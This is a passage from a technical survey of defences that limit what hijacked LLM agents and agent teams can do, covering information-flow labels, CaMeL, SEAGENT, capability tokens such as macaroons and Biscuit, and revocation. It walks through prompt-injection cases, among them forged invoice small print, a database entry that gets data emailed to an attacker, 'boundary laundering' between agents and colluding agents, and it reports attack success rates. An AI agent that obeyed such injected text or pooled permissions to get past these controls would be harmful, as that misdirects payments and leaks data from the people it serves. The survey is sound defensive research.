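Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it against a team built in AutoGen, with a coordinator and six specialists. The test applied one policy to the whole team, so it shows that Progent can limit what a team does to the outside world, but not that it can keep a reader from acting as a payer. For that, the invoice team would need a separate policy for each sub-agent, which Progent supports.

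### Harmless calls that combine into a leak

A sequence of calls can do harm even if every call satisfies its rule. With a limit of 5,000 per payment, the payer could still send ten payments of 4,900. An assistant allowed to read salary records and email suppliers can email the records to a supplier. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. A cap on the running total would prevent the overspending. The leak is harder to prevent because the rule for sending email must account for what the agent read earlier.

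Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea in a Microsoft system called FIDES. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, a summary of both gets the label {Ann, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Cara} = {Ben}, so the system may not send it to Ann or Cara. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted.

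Applied simply, this makes an agent nearly useless, because a single untrusted email in the conversation makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted data out of the conversation and gives the main model only a variable name, which it can pass to a tool. If the main model needs information about the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, but it cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

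With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without the policy checks, attacks got through FIDES too, and hiding the data reduced task success by 6.3%. The labels were therefore useful only with rules that refused certain calls. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the labels also last for just one run. If an agent saves an attacker's text to long-term memory, FIDES by itself has no record in a later run that the text was untrusted.

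### SEAGENT: rules about paths between agents

SEAGENT extends this kind of tracking to several agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe it as mandatory access control, meaning that central rules bind every agent whatever the agent or its developer would prefer. The rules refer to attributes instead of individual names:

| Labeled item | Attribute | Possible values |
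|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | low, moderate, high |
| Tool, database | Privacy | general, personal |
| Tool, database, agent | Integrity | trusted, unfiltered |

While the agents work, SEAGENT builds a graph of the information flow. It adds an arrow when an agent calls a tool, when the tool returns a result, and when one agent sends another a message. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT checks the graph for forbidden paths that end at that tool. One rule blocks any call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if a path leads to the call from unfiltered external data. SEAGENT allows a call that matches no rule, which is the opposite of Progent's default and goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

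For the fraudulent invoice, the graph would contain this path:

invoice tool → reader → coordinator → payer → payment tool

This path records the reader's influence on the payment, which the bank's chain of actors left out. But SEAGENT's published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, and the rule as written allows for one intermediate step, so the developer would have to add a longer version to match this path. The longer rule would also block legitimate payments, since every payment starts with an invoice from outside. The graph shows that the invoice influenced the payment but not whether the account number is right. The developer could have SEAGENT ask the user instead of refusing, but the user would then get a prompt for every payment.

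In the tests, SEAGENT reduced attack success to 0% on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. The evidence on teams of agents is much more limited. It is a worked example in which an untrusted web-search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAGENT detects the path and refuses the request.

Ji and colleagues measured task success on a different benchmark, API-Bank:

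| Tools needed | Correct, undefended | Correct, SEAGENT | False alarms | Time, undefended | Time, SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% | 10.8 s | 9.0 s |
| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% | 10.4 s | 11.2 s |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 15.5 s | 12.8 s |

Both false alarms came from agents that had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The same weakness would block the legitimate invoices. API-Bank seems to contain few tasks of this kind, so the low false-alarm rate may not hold for agents that mainly act on emails or documents from outside.

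Checking the graph took less than a hundredth of a second in tests with teams of agents. SEAGENT's memory component, which restores earlier information together with its place in the graph, added much more time. In another version of API-Bank, tasks with one or two tools took nearly six seconds with the component on and two with it off, and average correctness was 68.3% with it on and 73.0% with it off.

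The labels can be wrong. OpenAI's o1 labeled the tools and people corrected the results. On 80 tools, o1 and the people agreed closely overall but less well on sensitivity. For example, o1 gave a low sensitivity rating to a tool that opens web pages, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Most of SEAGENT's rules ignore low-sensitivity tools, so an error like this can let an attack through.

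### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing which tools an agent calls. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. For the invoice task, the program might list the invoices, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each, and send a payment. A second model, which has no tools, does the extraction. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

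The planning model never receives the small print, so the small print cannot add a call that changes the supplier's record. It can still change a value within the plan. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a homeowner who asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker added text with a different ID, and the agent followed its plan correctly and let the attacker in. The invoice program can prevent this with a policy that refuses any account number that came from an invoice. The homeowner's agent has no other source for the ID, so a similar policy would make the task impossible.

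Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a team is safe if each of its agents uses CaMeL. They built a team with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's program put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

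Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. They also prove that if a team has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, and its agents can base one call on the result of another, then some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The coordinator could tell the payer to "pay the invoice with the supplied details" and pass the details as variables, which the payer's planning model cannot read. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each model:

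| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The tests included no policies on where values came from, so they measured only how well the design protects the plan.

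Agents complete fewer tasks under this protection. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed a step missing from the program. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator's program used it without detecting the substitution.

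For the two strongest models, CaMeL gave up about one task in seven to prevent attacks that almost never succeeded in this benchmark. The benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the target, so they do not represent a determined attacker. If they did, this would be a poor trade. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. The case for using CaMeL with current models therefore rests more on its guarantee than on these attack rates.

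Even with this guarantee, untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan the program takes. The interpreter also does not track some indirect influences. For example, a variable can keep a trusted label even though its value depended on an untrusted condition. The proof covers only teams in which each agent has a single parent.

CaMeL also adds delay because it needs a second model to read untrusted material. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate from GPT-4 response times that reading ten emails this way could take more than ten seconds. Newer models will have different response times, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also describes the runtime overhead of information-flow methods as substantial and a problem for agents that have to respond quickly.

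### Checks that are out of date by the time of use

A correct decision can become wrong before the action takes effect, as it did when an attacker redirected a file link in Lazer and colleagues' tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found a similar problem in GitHub's MCP server. If someone adds to a proposed code change after a reviewer approves it but before an agent calls the tool that merges it, the tool may merge code that nobody reviewed. Checking again just before the merge leaves less time for such a change but doesn't rule it out.

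The solution is to include the approved version in the request. GitHub's own API lets a caller name the reviewed version, and GitHub rejects the merge if the proposal has changed. The tested MCP tool had no field for the version, so an agent limited to that tool could not make the merge safe. The invoice team needs the same precaution. When a manager approves a payment, the enforcement point should store the exact supplier, amount and account number, and release only a payment that matches all three.

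Stopping an agent is similarly difficult. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that approval, cancellation and timeout controls in common agent frameworks do not always prevent side effects. Withdrawing a permission can also fail to stop work already under way. Santos-Grueiro withdrew a program's permission to write to Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs, and waited until every server had applied the change. A request that had passed its check earlier still went through.

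Santos-Grueiro fixed this by adding a gate that blocks new uses of the permission and reports the withdrawal as complete only when earlier requests have finished. Without something similar, a manager who revokes the payer's access could see a confirmation while a payment is still on its way to the bank.

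## Capabilities and delegation to sub-agents

The payer's policy lets it send up to 5,000 to any supplier, whatever the task. It needs much less authority to settle a single invoice of 312, but nobody can write a new policy by hand for every sub-agent that exists for a minute. With capabilities, the coordinator can narrow the payer's authority itself. It copies its own payment token, adds restrictions to the copy, and gives the copy to the payer. This is safe only if any holder can add a restriction and no later holder can remove one.

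### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token for web services, called a macaroon, that carries a list of conditions, or caveats. A request succeeds only if all the caveats hold. The list is protected by a chain of HMACs, which are short codes calculated from a secret key and a message. Nobody can produce an HMAC without the key, and the HMAC does not reveal the key.

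Suppose a payment gateway holds the company's bank credential and issues the coordinator's macaroon. It picks a secret root key K and an identifier for the token, and calculates

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is a listed supplier")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 500").

The macaroon contains the identifier, the two caveats in readable form, and only the last code, s₂. The coordinator can add a caveat without contacting the gateway. It uses s₂ as a key to calculate s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount = 312"), then passes the payer a copy with s₃ in place of s₂. The payer cannot remove the new caveat, because it would need s₂, which it never received and cannot derive from s₃. The payer could add "amount ≤ 900", but the earlier limits would still apply.

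When the payer sends a request, the gateway recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with the code in the macaroon. It then tests each caveat against the request.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the coordinator could add a caveat requiring proof from the company's approval service, which would check with a manager and issue a second macaroon as that proof. The second macaroon can have its own conditions, such as expiring after a minute. The payer's program ties it to the original macaroon before sending both, so a dishonest recipient cannot reuse the proof elsewhere. The gateway needs no direct relationship with the approval service.

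### Biscuit

Checking a macaroon requires the key K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon that permits anything. This is acceptable when one service issues and checks its own tokens. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains why macaroons did not suit a hosting company, where a request passes through many services. Each service would need a copy of K, and an attacker who broke into any of them could create tokens with unlimited rights.

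Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. The issuer writes the token's rights in an "authority block" and signs it with the root private key. This signature also covers the public key of a temporary key pair, whose private key is included with the token. To narrow the token's rights, the holder writes a block of checks, generates another temporary key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the current private key. The holder then passes on a copy containing only the newest private key. A holder can also seal a token to prevent further narrowing.

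An example in Biscuit's documentation starts with a token that grants reading or writing on three files. The holder adds this check:

```
check if resource("/a/file1.txt"), operation("read")
```

The new token can read only that one file and is 385 bytes, up from 249. A holder might try to add a right instead of a check, such as the right to read a second file. According to Biscuit's specification, a later block may contain such a right, but by default the service's rules ignore rights stated outside the authority block.

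Macaroons and Biscuit are both less established than OAuth. In slides, Neil Madden (2024) recommends macaroons for some uses but lists the lack of a standard as a reason to avoid them. Biscuit has a written specification and is now an Eclipse Foundation project, with releases in 2025.

### The bound on a chain of delegation

Let A₀ be the set of requests that the original token permits, and Aᵢ the set that the token permits after i delegations. Let Cᵢ be the set of requests that satisfy the conditions added at step i. Since a request must satisfy the old conditions as well as the new ones,

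Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, and therefore Aᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ₋₁.

It follows by induction that Aₙ ⊆ A₀ for every n. With no delegations, the two sets are equal, and if Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ A₀, then Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ A₀. This holds regardless of who chose the conditions, so a hijacked coordinator can add useless caveats but cannot give the payer more authority than the coordinator had.

The proof covers individual requests but not the total number of requests. Suppose the coordinator may make five payments and gives each of three payers a token for five. No payer can exceed the coordinator's limit alone, but together they could make fifteen payments. To limit the total, the gateway must keep a shared count, counting each payment against the token used and every token above it in the chain.

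The bound fails when an agent has ambient authority, because its actual permissions are then Aₙ ∪ B, where B is everything it can do without the token. If the payer runs in a process that holds the shared bank credential, B includes every payment the bank accepts, and the narrow token restricts nothing. B also includes anything the agent can do with credentials it can find, such as the token in the PocketOS deletion. A developer who introduces capabilities therefore has to move the old credentials out of the agents' reach, and the gateway has to refuse calls without a token.

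The bound is easy to prove because the holder of a token can only narrow its permissions. Access matrices in general are much harder to analyze. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) considers systems whose commands test for certain permissions in the matrix and then add or delete permissions, or create new rows and columns. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands could put a given permission in a cell that lacked it.

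The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape has its own row and column, permissions stand for the symbols on the tape and the machine's state, and commands carry out the machine's steps. Creating a row extends the tape. One permission appears only if the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict whether it appears could also predict whether any given program will stop, which is impossible.

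Some access matrices can still be analyzed despite this result. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one elementary change. But a framework that lets agents create other agents and rewrite permissions under arbitrary conditions may have no general test for what an agent could eventually obtain. If agents can only narrow the permissions they were given, A₀ is an upper limit on what they can obtain.

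### One payment of 312

Suppose the coordinator's token permits payments of up to 500 to listed suppliers. The gateway keeps the list, with each supplier's account number, and the coordinator can no longer change it. At 10:00 the coordinator starts a payer to settle an invoice from the supplier Harbour Paper. It gives the payer a copy of the token with four added conditions: the payee is Harbour Paper, the amount is 312, the time is before 10:10, and the copy works only once.

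Now suppose an attacker's text has taken over the payer's model and the payer has no other credential. The gateway would treat its requests as follows:

| Request from the hijacked payer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 312 to the attacker's account | fails | The payee is wrong, and not on the list |
| Pay 312 to another listed supplier | fails | The coordinator could do this, but the payer's token names Harbour Paper |
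| Pay 480 to Harbour Paper | fails | The amount must be 312 |
| Pay 312 to Harbour Paper at 10:14 | fails | The token has expired |
| Change Harbour Paper's account number | fails | The token covers only payments |
| Pay 312 to Harbour Paper at 10:03 | succeeds | Every condition holds, even if the invoice is forged |
| Repeat that payment at 10:04 | fails | The single use is gone |
| Pay with confidential text in the reference field | succeeds, if the first use | No condition covers that field |

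The same bound limits the harm from the coordinator's mistakes. If the coordinator is misled by the small print and puts the attacker's account number into the payer's token, the payer can't pay anyone, because the token allows only that account and the account is not on the gateway's list.

A hijacked payer can therefore misdirect at most 312, and only to Harbour Paper. A hijacked coordinator can misdirect more because its grant doesn't limit the total. It could start ten payers with tokens for 500 each and send 5,000 to listed suppliers. An attacker who is a listed supplier, or has taken over a listed supplier's bank account, would profit from that. The coordinator's own token needs a cap on the running total of payments.

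### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that issues a capability for each tool call. The agent submits a proposed call with a declared intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token, and a separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the MCP server. Each token has thirteen signed fields:

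| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who may use the token | agent, session |
| What it permits | action, resource, declared intent, number of calls |
| When it is valid | time of issue, expiry time |
| Conditions for issuing it | agent's trust score, capabilities it must already hold, capabilities it may not combine |
| Record-keeping | token identifier, reference to the log entry |

The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The engine must not have sandboxed the agent for earlier behavior, the capability must exist in the catalog, and the policy must allow the declared intent. The agent must have a high enough trust score and any prerequisite capabilities, and the new capability must not create a forbidden combination. Protected arguments must also come from a trusted source, so a payment to an account in the user's request meets this condition, but a payment to an account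 that appears only in an untrusted document does not. The model declares its own intent, so the declaration is not evidence of a good purpose.

The gateway then verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and still has calls left. It also compares the agent, action and resource in the token with those in the request.

The trust score starts at 0.8. Each denied or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. After two denied or suspicious calls, the agent loses its write permissions, and after three, the system sandboxes it. These restrictions can contain a hijacked agent, but an attacker could also trigger them to stop legitimate work. The example banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. One denied call lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then can't send money until 79 normal outcomes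 bring the score back to 0.8.

An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the remaining number of further delegations, with primes for the child token. The system requires

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The gateway checks each link in the chain back to the original token. These rules satisfy the subset proof for individual requests, but they allow less narrowing than a macaroon. In the invoice example, the coordinator could limit the payer to one call and ten minutes, but the resource would still be the same set of bank transfers. Only the policy's other checks could limit the transfer to Harbour Paper or to 312. The rule for b compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it does not stop several children from together exceeding the parent's total.

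Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. Task success is the share of user tasks that the agent completed:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with | Task success under attack, without → with | Change in task success with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
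| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks required only a text reply, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. The others used arguments the policy did not protect or fields it did not label.

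The reductions are large, though each figure comes from one run. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made it easier to mislead. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before testing and included no rules about particular attacks, but a company would have to write its policies without knowing future tasks. Knowing the tasks also gave AgentCap an advantage over Progent, which used policies written by a model during each task. Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack with GPT-4o, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap.

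These benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation because they test one agent at a time. When the policy engine approves a call and the same agent immediately uses the resulting token, the approval provides most of the protection, so a policy check without tokens might have stopped the same attacks. The evidence on delegation comes from scripted scenarios, in which the system rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token's permissions or use the token in another session.

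### A broker that issues every token

The holder of a macaroon can narrow its permissions without asking anyone. Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* instead introduces a broker. An agent that wants to delegate sends its token to the broker, which issues a narrower one that expires quickly and works only for the receiving program. The broker also checks every tool call and logs the chain of delegation. Having a broker provides one place to record and revoke permissions, but no agent can delegate while it is down.

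The implementation, about 160 lines of Python, resisted eleven attacks on its design, including removing a restriction, delegating someone else's token, and using the child of a revoked token. In another test, it rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. That test could have found a mistake in how the code reads tokens, but it adds little evidence about the cryptography, since random guesses at a sound signature almost never succeed.

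Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every delegation when it had a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

Both numbers follow largely from the setup. The bearer token permitted everything by definition, so the first number is the size of the environment. The second is the average size of the sub-tasks that the test program generated. An environment twice as large would have doubled the ratio between them, and sub-tasks of 150 actions would have reduced it from thousands to 1 down to 54 to 1. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices and instead emphasize the invariant that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and not on the environment.

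The code maintained this invariant in 2,000 test cases. However, the test program always had exact information about what each sub-task needed, so the results don't show that people or agents would choose such small grants in practice. The test used no language model, and the broker has not yet run inside a real agent framework.

### Capabilities in the runtime and the language

Some designs build capabilities into the software that runs the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that change as they work, for example by loading skills, writing new tools and starting child processes. These changes can expand the set of actions the model can request, but they don't give it new permissions on existing resources. A new tool still has to pass the same checks when it opens a file, and a child process receives the same permissions as its parent or fewer.

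Zhang's runtime also handles crashes that occur while a single-use permission is being used. If the program crashes while sending the payment of 312, it may be unable to determine whether the bank received the request, and restoring the payer's permission could cause a double payment. The runtime therefore reserves the permission before sending the request and restores it only if it can establish that the request was never sent. Otherwise, it treats the permission as used and does not retry automatically.

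In 33 scripted tasks, the complete runtime performed 119 actions, none of them unauthorized. Without the narrowing of child permissions, it performed 120, one of them unauthorized. This confirms that the narrowing has an effect, but the rate doesn't estimate how often removing it would cause harm, because the rate depends on how many of the scripts try to exploit its absence. The runtime cannot control what programs such as local MCP servers do outside its checks.

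A programming language can enforce limits before anything runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, had agents write short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. In this version of the language, a capability is a value in the program, and the compiler tracks which other values could use it. A payment capability might exist only within one block of code:

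```
val kept = withPayment("Harbour Paper", 312): pay =>
  () => pay.send()
kept()
```

Here the agent tries to return a function that could send the payment after the block has ended. The compiler rejects the program because the function still depends on `pay`, so the capability cannot be used after its block ends.

The compiler can also require that a function use no capabilities at all. Odersky and colleagues put secret files in a wrapper that only such functions can process. The agent can have a secret report summarized by a trusted local model, but it cannot print the text or send it anywhere. They compared agents with and without the wrapper in 131 trials per model, most with injected instructions and some with direct requests for secrets:

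| Model | Trials with a leak, no wrapper | Trials with a leak, wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed, no wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 | 0 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The agents performed about as well writing typed programs as they did with ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service, typed programs raised three models' scores by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

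The compiler's guarantee covers only code written in the language it checks, so if the agent may start an outside program, the compiler has no control over what that program does. An agent could also reveal a little about a secret through how long its program runs. For teams of agents, Odersky and colleagues propose that an agent give each sub-agent a subset of its capabilities and that the compiler reject any sub-agent code that needs more, but they have not yet tested this.

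### Authority that outlives its task

A common objection to capabilities is that they cannot be revoked. An administrator can remove a permission from an access-control list by deleting one entry, but a token may exist in many copies, and the issuer may not know who has them. The theft of Zscaler's unused Drift token showed that lingering permissions are dangerous.

A token can be revoked without finding its copies. In Biscuit, each block's signature serves as a revocation identifier, and a service can refuse any token that contains an identifier on a revocation list. Every token made from the coordinator's token includes the coordinator's blocks, so listing the identifier of the last of those blocks cancels the coordinator's token and all the payers' tokens. Listing only the identifier of the block added for one payer cancels that payer's token and any made from it. For capabilities inside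 a program, Miller and colleagues make revocation possible by handing out a go-between that passes requests on until its owner switches it off.

These methods complicate revocation. A service can check a Biscuit's signature without contacting anyone, but it needs a current revocation list to detect a revoked token. According to Biscuit's documentation, other software has to maintain that list. Revocation can also fail to stop a request that has already passed its check, as Santos-Grueiro found with Kafka.

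Short lifetimes reduce the need for a list of revoked tokens. Birgisson and colleagues note that macaroons are efficient enough to be issued for only seconds at a time. But a task may end before or after its token expires. If the payer finishes at 10:01, its token stays valid until 10:10 and is harmless only because it can be used just once. A reusable token for reading invoices would still work for those nine minutes. A longer job might outlast its token, and a program that renews tokens automatically would also renew them for a hijacked agent.

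A caveat can tie the token to the task instead. The coordinator could require fresh proof that the invoice is still open, issued by the program that tracks the work. Once that program closes the invoice, it stops issuing proofs, and the payer's token becomes useless when the last proof expires. The drawback is that every payment then depends on one more service.

Restoring a saved copy of an agent can also restore its old permissions. Suppose an agent has permission to make one payment, and someone saves its state before it pays and restores that state afterward. If the saved state includes the count of remaining uses, the agent can pay again. Zhang's runtime compares a copy's permissions with those currently in force and drops any that are expired, revoked, or limited to a number of uses.

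### Agents that pool their permissions

Two agents can cooperate to do what neither could do alone. Tying each token to its holder prevents them from exchanging tokens, but one agent can still make a request on the other's behalf. Several hijacked agents can together make any request that at least one of them has permission to make.

The subset proof still limits what colluding agents can do together. If every token descends from the coordinator's, each agent's permission set lies within A₀, and so does the union of those sets. Ten colluding payers can make only payments that the coordinator's token allows, and a shared count at the gateway also limits how many they make. If some agents received permissions from elsewhere, the limit is the union of all the original grants.

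That limit may still include harmful combinations, such as reading salary records and emailing suppliers. If the coordinator delegates these permissions to different sub-agents, the first can pass the records to the second, and both requests are within A₀. AgentCap's policies can forbid an agent session from holding both capabilities at once. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, however, this rule covers the tokens an agent holds, not what it remembers. An agent could read the records, wait for that token to expire, and then obtain the token for email. Preventing this requires tracking the data, as FIDES does with its labels.

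### Misuse within the grant

*Delegation Without Trust* lists the confused deputy among the threats its broker blocks. But the broker can refuse only requests that fall outside the delegated permissions, so it cannot stop an attack that stays within them. For example, a forged invoice for 312 from Harbour Paper would pass every check the broker makes.

The grant still limits the loss. The forger can obtain one payment of 312 through the payer, but could have emptied the account with the original shared credential. A smaller grant reduces the possible loss further, but the agent may then lack something its task needs, so someone has to work out how small the grant can be.

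Adding conditions can help where the company has independent information. The coordinator could require that the invoice match a purchase order, or that the approval service confirm delivery of the goods. But if an employee has already approved a false purchase order, the payment will satisfy those conditions too.

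## Working out the smallest set of permissions for a task

The coordinator could give the payer a token for one payment of 312 to Harbour Paper because it already had the supplier's name and the amount. The accounts manager's original request, "settle this week's invoices", contains neither. An enforcement point applies whatever policy it has, but an open-ended request doesn't specify which permissions the policy should contain. Coding agents have the same problem. Qu and colleagues point out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope from context.

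### Excess and shortfall

Let N be the set of permissions that a task needs and G the set that someone grants. A grant can be wrong in two ways:

excess = |G \ N| / |G|

shortfall = |N \ G| / |N|

Excess is the share of the granted permissions that the task does not need. Shortfall is the share of the needed permissions that nobody granted. Studies of agents often report precision, which is 1 − excess, and recall, which is 1 − shortfall.

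Suppose the coordinator starts a sub-agent to compare one Harbour Paper invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and to report any difference:

| Permission | Needed | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the Harbour Paper invoice | yes | yes |
| Read Harbour Paper's supplier record | yes | yes |
| Report to the coordinator | yes | yes |
| Read the purchase order | yes | no |
| Read all other invoices | no | yes |
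| Change supplier records | no | yes |

The task needs four permissions, and the sub-agent has three of them plus two it doesn't need. The excess is 2/5, or 40%, of the permissions it has, and the shortfall is 1/4, or 25%, of the permissions it needs. Precision is therefore 60% and recall is 75%.

Neither number means much alone, since granting everything brings the shortfall to zero. Both also count every permission equally, so the power to change supplier records counts the same as the power to read another invoice. Both depend on how finely the system divides permissions. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object that OAuth attaches permissions to a general operation such as "transfer" and not to the specific one a request implies, such as sending $100 to Bob. If "make payments" is a single permission, an agent that needs to make one payment has no measured excess, even though it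 could empty the account.

Researchers who build a benchmark can settle N in advance, as Tu and Tu did when they reviewed and fixed the authority each task required. Real requests don't come with N specified, and sometimes there is no single correct N. Suppose the sub-agent could find the order either in the purchasing system or in an email archive. Either permission is enough on its own, so there are two smallest sets, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous, which may have removed some cases like this.

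The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent first needs one source file, its test and the command that runs the test. Later it needs a second file for a short time. A fixed list has to include the second file from the start, so the agent has excess permission for much of the run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to that file when the agent needs it and withdraws the access afterward.

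### Why a log of use does not show need

A company could run an agent with broad permissions for a month, log which ones it uses, and grant only those from then on. Researchers have derived sandbox policies for Android apps and Linux containers in roughly this way.

A policy copied from such a log can give an agent permissions it doesn't need and also leave out ones it does. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that a successful run may open several files when only one was necessary. If the reader opens every invoice in the folder to find the right one, the log makes the whole folder look necessary. If injected text misled the agent during that month, the log includes the attacker's actions too. The log also omits permissions for rare actions, such as refunds, that didn't come up that month.

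### Policies written by hand

Besides logs, a policy can come from a developer, from the calls an agent plans to make, from a model's reading of the request, or from experiments:

| Source of the policy | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's knowledge | Which limits the company intends | Foreseeing the tasks |
| The agent's planned calls | The narrowest permissions that allow the plan | A good plan |
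| A model's reading of the request | A plausible match to an unfamiliar task | A model that is neither mistaken nor misled |
| Rerunning the task with less access | That a particular permission was unnecessary | Good tests and a safe place to rerun |

A developer knows things that no tool can work out, for example that the reader must never make payments. However, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing a correct policy takes security expertise and that a policy fixed in advance often fits changing tasks poorly.

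They also found that professional developers request too much. They examined nine connectors, which link ChatGPT or Claude to a user's accounts at other services. For each, they compared the permissions requested with the smallest set that would support the connector's actions, and counted the methods (operations a service offers to programs) that each set allowed. Six connectors had requested more than they needed:

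| Connector | Methods allowed by the request | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient set | Minimum excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 36% |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 59% |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 43% |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 | 40% |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 9% |

The last column is a minimum because even the smallest sufficient set may allow methods that the connector never calls. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their permissions also allowed them to change and delete emails and events. These figures are from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

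### MiniScope: permissions for a planned set of calls

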